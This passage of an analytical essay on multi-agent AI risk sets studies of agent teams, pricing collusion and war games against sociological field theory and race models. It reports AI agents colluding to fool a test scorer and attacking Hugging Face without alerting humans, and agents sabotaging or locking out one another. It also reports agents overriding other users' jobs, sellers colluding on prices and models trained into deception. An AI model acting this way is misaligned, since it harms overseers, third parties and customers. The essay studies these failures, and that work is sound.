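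*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which all five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, also escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. A 2025 study of 12 newer models had similar results. The models in all these studies predate the strongest ones of late 2026, which may behave differently. Their moves in a game also don't show what they would recommend if they believed real lives were at stake.

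### Whether leaders would delegate so much

In the discussion of Critch's essay, Carl Shulman argued that AI which served its own government honestly would warn it of a coming catastrophe. A commenter replied with a version of Flash War in which nobody lies or knowingly takes a huge risk:

1. Leaders hand military decisions to AI systems that they wrongly believe to be highly competent.
2. The systems, which largely want what the leaders want, commit themselves to instant retaliation and sincerely advise that this is safe.
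3. Something triggers the commitments. The war moves too fast for the leaders to stop it, or they decide that the AI is still more likely than they are to save them.

Shulman found the first step the least plausible. He doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand over so much to systems that were so bad at this job. He expected AI powerful enough to launch nuclear weapons without human direction to be reasonably good at forecasting the danger. Bargaining between two such systems could still fail and destroy both countries, but the leaders should have received a realistic estimate of that risk beforehand.

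The commenter was less sure, because leaders might see AI outperform people in many fields and assume that it would do so in war, and competition might discourage them from testing that assumption properly. Governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. The commenter added that if leaders do learn to judge their systems correctly, it may be because researchers have already done much work on how AI systems handle conflict.

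The 2026 experiments partly support the commenter. Jensen and colleagues found that a model's behaviour in one area of nuclear policy poorly predicted its behaviour in another. For example, Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. In Payne's games without deadlines, Claude predicted its opponents' moves fairly accurately. But in one game with a deadline, it interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve, predicted at most a nuclear demonstration on the next-to-last turn, and lost when GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike.

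Shulman had much more capable AI in mind, and better forecasting would make his scenario more likely. But a rival AI's behavior may remain hard to forecast, because that AI would be improving too and its owners would have strong reasons to hide how it works. War also provides few chances to check the forecasts. A system could predict many minor incidents correctly and still be wrong about the first one that leads to a nuclear exchange.

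## What groups of AI agents do

In Payne's war games, two AI systems played against each other. Other researchers have given larger groups of AI agents (language models that use software tools to carry out tasks) ordinary jobs such as writing code, booking appointments and setting prices. Unlike Critch's stories, these experiments can test his idea. A researcher can replace the model that runs the agents, keep the task and the rules the same, and see whether the group still reaches the same outcome.

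Lewis Hammond and colleagues sorted the ways such groups fail in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). In miscoordination, the agents want the same thing but get in each other's way, like two delivery robots that block a corridor because each is waiting for the other. In conflict, they want different things and fight although a compromise would suit them both, as when two assistants keep deleting each other's bookings for a meeting room. In collusion, they cooperate at somebody else's expense, for example when rival shops' pricing agents keep prices high. Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors:

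| Risk factor | Example |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | A bargaining agent can't tell whether the other side is bluffing, so a good deal falls through. |
| Network effects | One agent's mistake spreads to every agent that relies on its work. |
| Selection pressures | Customers keep choosing the sales agent that sells most, even if it lies. |
| Destabilising dynamics | Trading programs react to one another until the price collapses. |
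| Commitment and trust | Two companies would both slow down, but neither can prove that it will. |
| Emergent agency | A group pursues a goal that none of its members had alone. |
| Multi-agent security | A criminal splits a harmful job into harmless-looking parts and gives each to a different agent. |

If a failure is agent-agnostic, a change in the rules or roles should affect it more than a change of model.

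### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

People are often slower to help a stranger when others are present, because each person can assume that someone else will act. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, among AI agents. They gave the same job either to one agent or to a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. All nine ran on the same model.

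One job was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so even perfect software would have to treat 27 of them, which would bring the average cost to $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose which goal to miss.

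The teams' software caught fewer cases than the single agents' software. The difference was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, about 5 with Opus 4.1 and about 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second job, recommending news articles that were popular but not false, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models lost between 12 and 17. The teams did worse with all five models on both jobs, but the gap varied so much that a test of one model would have been a poor guide to the next. Results were similarly uneven in ten simulated consulting projects, with a clear gap for Opus 4.1, some gaps for Opus 4.7 and smaller ones for the rest.

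Teams may have done worse because they checked and fixed their work less often. In the agents' records for the sepsis task, teams tried out the finished program less often than single agents did, noticed less often that it missed patients, and fixed the problem less often when they did notice. Averaged over the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team, but only 4 points of that gap remained after Srinivasan and colleagues took those three behaviours into account. The behaviours explained less in the news task, where they consistently accounted for part of the gap with just one model.

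Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were sometimes told to look for safety problems, and neither did giving them a group chat. The most effective remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and put one programmer in charge of meeting them, with authority to change anybody's code. This brought the sepsis software back to the level of a single agent. In the news task it worked for every model except Opus 4.6, which still fell 8 points short.

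So a new role helped with nearly every model, much as Critch would expect. But all five models came from Anthropic, and their similar training may be why the role helped nearly all of them. The scoring also counted caution as success, while a hospital with a fixed budget might have preferred some of the teams' cheaper programs.

### Agents that serve different people

A company can appoint a safety lead for a team of agents because it owns them all, but nobody has that authority over agents that belong to different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served everyone with a group in which each person had their own agent. Its 77 scenarios covered four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, patients who needed urgent appointments at a full clinic, people arranging a joint meal or trip, and programmers trying to get their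 work into a release before the deadline. The study tested up to five models from three developers.

In the clinic, an agent succeeded if it booked the urgent patient in time and found a new slot for the patient it had displaced. These are the success rates when the facts about a patient's condition arrived over several calls:

| Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per patient |
|---|---|---|
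| Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 45% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70% | 45% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 76% | 68% |

Separate agents did worse with every model, but the gap shrank to 4 points or less for three of the five models when patients gave all the facts in one call.

The models also failed in different ways. In the computing-budget setting, agents running on GPT or Qwen models stopped or shrank other people's jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 did so roughly once every two runs, and Opus 5 never did. Yet groups of Opus 5 agents achieved only 30 per cent of the value of the best possible plan, against 64 per cent for a single Opus 5 agent. Many agents did nothing. As groups grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 per cent, and the share of Sol agents fell from 82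 to 25 per cent. The poor result therefore varied less from model to model than the behaviour that led to it.

No remedy worked in every scenario. For the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead with instructions to put the most valuable jobs first, and groups of four and eight Claude agents then outperformed the single agent. For meals and trips, letting only a lead place the order was no better than running the scenario again. The problem was that agents placed orders before reading their messages. When a rule blocked orders until the agent had read them, 73 per cent of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46 per cent when they were simply rerun. In the clinic, three extra instructions, including one to book before ending the call, raised the success rate of Opus 5 groups from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent.

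Agents can also interfere with each other because they are too alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a group of agents that had to share a job queue and had no other way to coordinate. They all chose to send requests as fast as they could, and in one run the queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

Small artificial differences between agents may help a group get more done. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs. When each agent saw a different private number, the average rose from 6.00 jobs to 7.25 with the model Sol, and from 5.04 to 7.25 with Gemini. Across all groups, agents chose each option about as often as when everyone in a group saw the same number, but the choices were spread more evenly among the groups.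 The numbers made no difference with Haiku, a smaller Claude model, because every agent always chose the same option.

### Agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic also gave three copies of one Claude model conflicting orders. Each had to convert the same program into a different programming language, and none knew about the others. Anthropic ran this test 120 times with each of several models.

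The agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage one another's work. This happened with every model, but the endings differed greatly. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the runs ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended when one agent locked the others out, or never ended at all. In several Mythos 5 runs the agents agreed to a speed contest between the languages, and the losers gave way. (The agent working in Rust, a fast language, had privately looked for a contest that seemed neutral but that it would probably win.)

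The start of the fight therefore looks agent-agnostic, as a structural account predicts, because incompatible orders produced a conflict whichever model received them. But using a different model was enough to end the conflict, which complicates Critch's argument. The copies of Mythos 5 were not simply gentler, since they often locked the others out before making peace.

### Sellers that keep prices high

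Sellers who collude to keep prices high solve a collective action problem like the one in the earlier payoff table, but their cooperation makes customers pay more. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested whether AI sellers' ability to cooperate in this way depends on the model. Four AI sellers offered similar products that cost 1.00 each to make. They set prices for 200 rounds and could see one another's past prices, but could not communicate.

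If each seller does the best it can against the others, the price is 1.33 and each earns 0.08 a round. A monopolist that owned all four would charge 2.05 and earn 0.20 from each. At that price the temptation to cheat is strong, because a seller that cuts its price to 1.50 earns 0.34 and leaves the others with 0.08 each. Lee measured collusion as

collusion index = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

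which is 0 for full competition and 1 for a perfect monopoly. He ran each of 11 combinations of models 20 times. These are seven of them:

| Sellers | Collusion index | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
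| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 of 20 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

The outcome in this market depends heavily on which models are selling, so it is not agent-agnostic. Replacing four Claude sellers with four DeepSeek sellers removed most of the collusion, and two GPT sellers were enough to stop most markets from settling. GPT's score was negative because its prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers stopped buying. Something similar happened in four of the all-Gemini runs, where prices stayed at the sellers' opening offer of 3.00 and each seller earned less than half as much as it would have under competition.

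Sellers using different software did not clearly collude less than sellers using the same software. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in uniform ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Gemini started with high prices, which led its partners to raise theirs, but it earned less than Claude or DeepSeek because they charged slightly less. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) similarly found that mixing large and small models did not deter collusion, because the large model set a high price and the small one followed it.

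Lee used each company's cheapest model with its reasoning at the lowest setting, so the results are weak evidence of how their strongest models would behave. They still show that "AI sellers collude" is too general a claim.

The rules of the market also affect whether agents keep prices high. In the experiments in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), agents that saw the full record of rivals' prices and set a new price every round could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Prices moved towards the competitive level among agents that saw only a summary of their own profits and revised their pricing about every 25 rounds. A regulator who examined only the model and its instructions would miss this difference.

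Banning communication between AI sellers may do little to prevent collusion. When Anthropic gave between three and eight Claude sellers a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. Instructions not to collude have had mixed results. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that prices responded to a simple request to avoid colluding. But Lee cites a study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which models chose how much companies would produce. In that study, a written ban failed, while outside enforcement reduced collusion. It also found about as much collusion between models from different developers as between copies of the same model. Enforcement seems safer because it doesn't depend on each model following instructions.

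### Training models to win an audience

In all these experiments the models stay the same while they compete, but real developers retrain their models and keep whatever sells. El and Zou (2025) imitated this in *Moloch's Bargain* by training language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users.

| Contest | What the models gained | What else increased |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
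| Election campaigns | 4.9% more of the vote | Disinformation, by 22.3%; populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | Disinformation, by 188.6%; promotion of harmful behaviour, by 16.3% |

The models became less honest despite explicit instructions to stay truthful, because training strengthened whatever pleased the audience, including some false claims. This is close to the process Hendrycks feared, in which buyers spread a trait they can't detect. The percentages are relative, so although disinformation on social media nearly tripled, it may have started from a low level.

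El and Zou found the same pattern in three quite different contests, so it doesn't seem to depend on what the models are selling. It may still depend on which model is used, and the pricing results are a reason not to assume otherwise. A natural rule change to try is rewarding accuracy as well as popularity, but someone would have to pay for checking accuracy, and in a competitive market whoever pays would lose sales.

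### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 a much larger group formed without anyone planning it. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Many of the tasks had no valid solution. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents gathered on an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Most of them wanted to fool the program that would score their work. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had included no such check.

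Much of this suggests a process whose members could be replaced. OpenAI erased an earlier message board on 6 July when it replaced the server that held it. Two days later the agents had new ones, and the founder of the main board apparently knew nothing about the others. The founder soon handed its notes to a newcomer that had more time left to run. The newcomer became the chief organiser and at first issued perhaps a fifth of all assignments. Two days later it issued only about a twentieth, and other organisers were leading the attack. In another case, an agent responsible for a shared file stopped answering, so a second agent announced a countdown, heard no objection and took over. When the first agent returned, it thanked the second.

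Refusals made no visible difference. One agent judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it, but of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours beforehand, more than 90 per cent took part. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". A few considered alerting a human, but none did.

Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to run experiments that could only help the rest, and the group did not have the usual problem of members leaving the work to others. In Hammond and colleagues' terms, this was collusion, and it worked because the agents were so willing to cooperate.

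There is also some evidence that particular agents mattered. The attack grew rapidly after one agent made a breakthrough and shared it, and hundreds of others changed what they were doing within hours. Early on 12 July many agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis had identified as the main organisers of the attack. METR could not establish why they stopped. Activity then fell sharply, a day before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents. If the process could replace any agent, others would be expected to take over. The loss of the organisers may explain why none did, but the group had also lost a large part of its workforce, and the attack had produced nothing useful about the scorer. Separating these explanations would require removing only the organisers.

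A bigger difficulty is that the agents were hardly different from one another. About 95 per cent were copies of a single research model and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. When one took over from another, the role usually passed to the same model with a different task and memory. If the decisions of any two agents have correlation *ρ*, then *n* agents provide about as much evidence as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

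independent ones. With an invented correlation of 0.1, the 533 agents count as about ten, and with 0.5 they count as two. Nobody has measured the real figure. The high turnout therefore tells us a good deal about that research model and much less about what a mixed group would have done.

Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* gives two more reasons for caution. First, an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the agents that found it may have been those most inclined to join in. Second, OpenAI believes that training its agents to work under a coordinating agent had taught them to defer to one another. Both points attribute more of the behavior to the model and its training, and less to the structure.

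The UK AI Security Institute reported in August that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had also coordinated with agents in other test runs. This is the nearest thing to a comparison with a different model, and it suggests that OpenAI's model was not unique. Anderson considers the Mythos 5 incident less serious, and he thinks Anthropic probably trains its agents in a similar way, so the two cases may share a cause.

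METR itself had reservations about the evidence. Its three investigators had six days to review more than a thousand very long records, too many to read themselves. They relied heavily on AI agents, which sometimes made mistakes or interpreted the records too charitably.

### From small groups to societies

An experiment can show that a kind of failure is possible, and researchers can rerun it with another model or rule, which nobody can do with a whole economy. But it can't show how common the failure is. Srinivasan and colleagues chose goals that no team could meet, and Paliskara and colleagues made sure there was never enough for everyone, but real teams sometimes have achievable goals and enough resources.

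Most of the experiments also leave out the competitive pressure that drives the Production Web. In Lee's market, a seller that earns nothing for 200 rounds stays in the market to the end, and no new sellers enter. In a real market, a model that is bad at colluding might disappear within a year because shops would stop paying for it. The differences between models that are evidence against Critch in the laboratory could then fade as sellers moved to the most profitable model. They could also persist if buyers cared more about price, convenience or the law. El and Zou come closest to including this pressure, because their training rewards success, but they cover only one step of a process that would take years.

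Experiments are also limited in size. Running 74 of the scenarios in *Worse Together* once, with one Claude Opus 5 agent per user, uses about 3.4 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. Few researchers can afford to repeat that with thousands of agents. Anthropic also expects agents outside the laboratory to behave less uniformly, since they will have different histories and come from different companies.

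Lee cites some evidence from a real market, a study by Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations that used pricing software. Where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose after both adopted the software, but not when only one did. The stations had real customers and could go out of business, yet the result still depended more on the combination of sellers than on either one. As shops adopt AI pricing agents from different suppliers at different times, economists will be able to make the same comparison and see whether the choice of model matters.

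## What sociology explains and what it finds missing

Sociologists often explain what people and organisations do by their position among others. This kind of explanation fits German petrol stations, since whether pricing software raised a station's margins depended on what its local competitor did. Critch thinks researchers who worry about extinction have made too little use of this kind of work. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he complains that scholars in the humanities and social sciences discover most of the risks from agent-agnostic processes, and that few people who study these processes technically also study how AI could cause extinction.

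He takes the concept of a field from sociology and summarises it as a social arena where the surrounding structure, rather than freedom or chance, explains what people want and do.

### Positions in a field

The concept of a field comes from physics. Iron filings scattered around a magnet form curves, and each filing's direction depends on its place, so any other filing there would point the same way. Martin (2016), in *Field Theory and Self-Organization*, follows this idea from early work on magnetism through Gestalt psychology to sociology, and describes the parts of a field as "largely interchangeable units", which is very close to what Critch means by agent-agnostic. In a 2003 article that Critch cites, Martin stressed that a social field works through people's own motives. For example, a new chief executive who never cared about market share may soon care a great deal if investors, journalists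 and staff all judge her by it.

Companies differ far more than iron filings do, so sociologists also need to say which positions a field contains. Fligstein and McAdam (2011), in *Toward a General Theory of Strategic Action Fields*, describe a field as a social order whose members take account of one another and broadly understand what is at stake, who has power and which moves are acceptable. It has up to three kinds of member:

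- Incumbents have the most influence, and the rules tend to favour them.
- Challengers have less influence. They usually follow the rules, often grudgingly, while they wait for an opening.
- Governance units are the field's own rule-keepers, such as trade associations. They may present themselves as neutral but usually protect the incumbents.

Government regulators stand outside the field, although they have authority over it.

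A field's boundaries depend on what its members are competing for. The United States has about 2,500 four-year colleges and universities, but each normally competes with the few it considers its peers. If a bill in Congress threatened the tax status of all of them, they would probably unite against it and form a single field until the fight ended.

Fligstein and McAdam think crises in a field usually begin with a shock from a neighbouring field, as when the collapse of subprime mortgages threw many other industries into chaos. Most shocks pass without a fight, because incumbents have money and allies. Open conflict starts only if somebody sees the shock as a threat or an opportunity, has an organisation that can act on it, and breaks the field's rules in a way that makes others respond. The conflict ends when people are again sure of the rules, often because a government has imposed them.

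### From rules to fields to processes

Critch puts the connection with his own concept in one line: "mechanisms cause fields, and fields cause RAAPs". By a mechanism he means what economists mean, a set of rules that turns people's choices into results, as an auction turns bids into a sale. He doesn't work through an example, but the AI industry could supply one:

1. Investors put their money into whichever laboratory has the best test scores, and everyone can see the scores. This is the mechanism.
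2. Laboratories watch one another's scores, hire people who can raise them, and treat a fall in the rankings as a defeat even when sales are good. They now form a field.
3. AI advances at a pace that no laboratory chose. If one drops out, investors give its share of the money to the others, and the pace recovers. This is the agent-agnostic process.

If the chain is right, reformers should start with the rules, so Critch describes avoiding unsafe processes as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with writing rules that lead self-interested people to a good result.

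Fligstein and McAdam give a reason to doubt that this would be enough. Incumbents shape a field's rules as well as obey them, so fields also cause mechanisms. If a reformer persuaded investors to reward safety instead of test scores, the leading laboratories would have the money and connections to influence how investors measured safety. This makes harmful processes more robust than Critch's one-way chain implies, because the people who gain from a rule will often try to restore it.

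Gilbert, who helped Critch develop the concept, applies it to "path-dependent" behaviour, in which early decisions limit later ones (tkgilbert). Railways are a standard example. Before the American Civil War, the United States had more than twenty incompatible track gauges, and the Union's victory helped to make one of them the standard. Who won mattered a great deal at that stage, but once thousands of miles of track had the same width, no single railway company could easily change it. A process may therefore depend heavily on particular actors at the start and hardly at all later, which would make early decisions about AI especially valuable.

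### Why organisations grow alike

Critch explains similar conduct among companies mainly by competition, which removes those that act differently. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), DiMaggio and Powell argued that the state and the professions had become more important than the market in making organisations alike. They called the result institutional isomorphism and gave three causes.

Organisations conform for three reasons. The first is coercion by governments, funders and others they depend on. The second is imitation, which is most tempting when nobody knows what works, because a mistake is easier to defend if a respected rival made the same choice. The third is shared professional norms, since people with the same training bring the same ideas of good practice to every employer. Later research has found strong evidence for imitation and mixed evidence for the other two. It also suggests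 that conformity improves an organisation's reputation more than its results.

AI laboratories are exposed to all three. They depend on a few chip suppliers and very large investors, nobody knows how to prove that a powerful model is safe, and staff move between companies and read the same papers. DiMaggio and Powell therefore give a reason to think that imitation, as well as competition, may help explain why Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies have similar clauses about careless rivals.

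The two explanations imply different remedies. If competition is the cause, easing it should allow companies to restore their old promises. If imitation is the cause, the clauses could survive long after competition eases, but one admired company might lead others to drop them by doing so first. Researchers could test for imitation by looking at features that bring no competitive advantage, such as the layout of a safety framework or the names of its risk levels. If companies copy one another on these, they are probably copying elsewhere too.

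### AI developers as a field

Field theory is most useful when it says in advance what each position rewards. For AI developers in late 2026, the positions might look like this:

| Position | Who holds it | What the position rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Frequent releases, secrecy about the best models, and common rules that suit companies already at the front |
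| Challenger | The Chinese makers of GLM and Kimi | Copying the leaders, charging less, and giving away model weights to win users |
| Rule-keeper | The Frontier Model Forum, which leading companies founded | Standards that its members can already meet |
| Supplier, outside the field | Nvidia | Selling to as many developers as the law allows |
| Official, outside the field | The US government, California, the European Commission | Visible action after an incident, without driving the industry elsewhere |

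Suppose that Anthropic and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, swapped places. Moonshot would have the leading model, the investors and the chips, while Anthropic would be several months behind and short of computing power. If position explains conduct, Moonshot would stop publishing the weights of its best models, object when others trained on its models' answers, and start to favor a slower pace. Anthropic would cut its prices and perhaps give models away. But Moonshot would still have to obey Chinese rules on political content, and Anthropic's staff would still have joined because they worried about AI. If OpenAI and Anthropic swapped places, much less would change, because both are incumbents.

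History offers some support. Meta in the United States and DeepSeek in China both published the weights of models that were close to the best, while OpenAI kept GPT-4 behind a paid service. Meta and DeepSeek have little in common apart from their position. But among the incumbents, Google DeepMind tightened its safety requirements while Anthropic loosened its own. Fligstein and McAdam could explain the difference by "social skill", their term for people's ability to read others and win their cooperation. The trouble is that an explanation which falls back on skill whenever position fails can account for anything, and critics have long called field theory circular for similar reasons. The positions in the table therefore need to lead to predictions that could turn out wrong:

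1. If a company that publishes its weights takes a clear lead, it will stop publishing those of its best model within about a year.
2. Any voluntary industry standard will mostly require what the incumbents already do.
3. The leading laboratories will press for common rules while they are close together. One that gets a year ahead will lose interest in rules that bind it.

The third prediction draws on Fligstein and McAdam's proposal that rivals with roughly equal resources tend to form coalitions, while unequal resources lead to a hierarchy. It is in direct tension with Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which teams take the fewest precautions when they are closest. In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders called for common limits and Amodei argued for a slower pace, which fits the sociologists' proposal. OpenAI and Anthropic had also weakened their own promises, which fits the race model.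 Rivals who are nearly equal seem more tempted to be careless but also more interested in an agreement, so the outcome may depend on whether anyone can enforce one.

### When competition selects a technology

A theory of positions still leaves largely open whether people could refuse a technology altogether. Technological determinists doubt that they could. In the strong version of their view, technology develops by its own logic and society adapts. In a weaker version, society has some influence but technology has more. Most historians and sociologists of technology reject the strong version because people have redesigned, regulated or ignored many inventions.

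In 2015, Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the essay comparing structural risk to an avalanche, offered a way to reconcile the two sides. He argued that how much people's choices matter depends on scale. They can matter a great deal in one company or one decade. Over longer periods and across many countries, economic and military competition narrows the options, because societies that give up too much strength lose out to others or copy them. He called this mechanism military–economic adaptationism. It is similar to Critch's control loop, with whole societies in place of companies.

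After Japan's civil wars ended in the early 17th century, its Tokugawa rulers restricted gun-making and most contact with foreigners. They could manage without modern artillery for over two centuries because no strong rival was nearby. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan rebuilt its army and navy on Western lines within a few decades. Someone who studied only 18th-century Japan would have overestimated how freely a country can refuse a weapon.

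Competition selects a technology only if refusing it would greatly weaken a country and the country has no shelter from its rivals. Governments could give up chemicals that damage the ozone layer partly because substitutes were affordable. AI that speeds up research, factories and armies would be much harder to give up. A country's exposure to its rivals depends partly on the balance of power. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that states adopt new technology to avoid attack or coercion, and that the structure of the international system determines how strongly their leaders feel this pressure. If they are right, leaders in a world of several AI powers would hurry to adopt AI, while the rulers of a singleton could take their time.

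Dafoe's mechanism supports Critch over the long run, but less so over the next few years, when much of the danger may lie. It allows for long delays, such as Japan's, which lasted more than two hundred years. The mechanism is a strong reason to doubt that most countries could do without AI until 2100, but no reason to doubt that several governments could restrict it until 2035.

### Feedback that would slow the damage

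Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks recent scenarios of gradual disaster are still too deterministic. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026, he examines the disempowerment argument of Kulveit and colleagues and a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which manipulation, security breaches, surveillance, economic disruption and lost rights build up together until society collapses. Jedlička says the many feedback loops in both scenarios all make things worse. He finds none that would slow the risks down, such as angry voters electing a government that restricts AI.

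This criticism is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss such restraints and why AI would weaken them. But they say much less about how people might fight back, and largely assume that automated policing would prevent a revolution.

Jedlička first objects that the scenarios ignore how people interpret AI. People respond to what they believe AI is doing, which may differ from what it does. He remarks that the true cause of corporate layoffs may matter less than whom the public holds responsible. So employers who blame AI for job cuts caused by weak sales still give AI's opponents a grievance.

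People who share an interpretation may then organise. Jedlička imagines two camps, with "AI loyalists" including AI companies, their workers and everyone else whose income depends on the industry. Their opponents would be people who know AI mainly as the reason they lost a job or a say in their work. Many opponents would be highly skilled professionals, unlike most earlier victims of automation, and may be better at organising. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand limits on AI, and won some.

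Personal relationships could strengthen either camp. People who feel a machine restricts their freedom may push back, a response psychologists call reactance. Others may become attached to it. Jedlička cites a 2026 experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and sought comfort from them when their mothers were away. A generation that grew up with talking companions might defend AI against restrictions. Social feedback can therefore speed up or slow the loss of human influence.

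Countries may also take different paths. The European Union has stronger protections for workers and stricter AI laws, the Chinese Communist Party can control both companies and public debate, and the United States has relied more on voluntary standards. Jedlička concludes that the same kind of disempowerment is unlikely to happen everywhere. However, Dafoe's mechanism is a reason to doubt that these differences would last. In one version of the Production Web, strict countries relax their rules because lenient ones are booming. These differences would protect people for long only if the stricter countries could keep up or had enough power to make others adopt similar rules.

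### How expecting a race can start one

Interpretation matters most when believing something makes it true. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. His example was a sound bank whose customers hear a rumour that it is about to fail. They rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because no bank keeps all its deposits in cash.

Races can start in a similar way. Suppose that two countries, A and B, can each wait until advanced AI is safer or race to build it now. The payoffs are invented:

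| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 0, B gets 8 |
| **A races** | A gets 8, B gets 0 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

Each country prefers to wait if the other waits, and to race if the other races. If A thinks B will race with probability *p*, its options are worth

wait: 10(1 − *p*)

race: 8(1 − *p*) + 4*p*

Waiting is better only if *p* is below one third. Suppose A first estimates *p* at 20 per cent and waits. A false report that B has begun a secret project then raises A's estimate to 50 per cent. Racing is now worth 6 to A and waiting only 5, so A races. B sees this and races too, and the report comes true. Both end up with 4 instead of 10, although neither wanted a race.

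This differs from the case of the two companies that skipped their safety tests. Each company was better off skipping them whatever the other did, so their expectations made no difference. A prophecy can be self-fulfilling only if people would have held back had they trusted one another.

Expectations can also change the payoff from racing. In September 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, took the remark as a sign that belief in AI's importance was spreading across regions and industries. If A's leaders share Putin's view, racing against a country that waits might be worth 12 to them instead of 8. Racing is then better for A than waiting at every value of *p*, and reassurance from B no longer helps. Inspections might solve a problem of trust,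 but if talk of world domination raises the payoff from racing this much, preventing a race requires penalties.

Jedlička's concept of a social singularity builds on Merton. The technological singularity is the hypothetical point at which AI begins to improve itself beyond human control or understanding. A social singularity would occur when people's reactions to that prospect became strong enough to redirect AI development. This could happen years before the technology arrived, or even if it never did. Protest or slow regulation alone would not qualify.

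A prophecy may also defeat itself. If warnings of catastrophe persuade governments to stop the most dangerous projects, the catastrophe does not happen, and sceptics can say it never would have. Critch's stories were presumably meant to work this way. But they could have the opposite effect on a reader who concludes that a race is unavoidable and that it is sensible to try to win it.

### Resistance in 2026

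In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Shocks like this can unsettle a field, and this one led to new safeguards and legal action.

| 2026 | What the companies did | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI disclosed the attack | |
| August | OpenAI paused some training and described new safeguards | |
| September | OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before training runs continue | California announced an investigation and served a subpoena |
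| October | | The Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI |
| November | Anthropic postponed training its next generation of models | California sued OpenAI |
| December | | Reports appeared of planned European investigations into both companies |

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI published a report on 26 August describing more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring. California served its subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. Judging by these dates, California's legal action came after OpenAI's changes and did not cause them.

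It is harder to tell whether the Federal Trade Commission influenced these changes. CBS News reported in October that the agency had begun an investigation over the summer into possible violations of consumer protection law, so OpenAI may have known about it when it wrote its August report. The European investigations cannot have directly caused any of the changes, because on 4 December, according to Reuters, the European Commission was still planning to open them.

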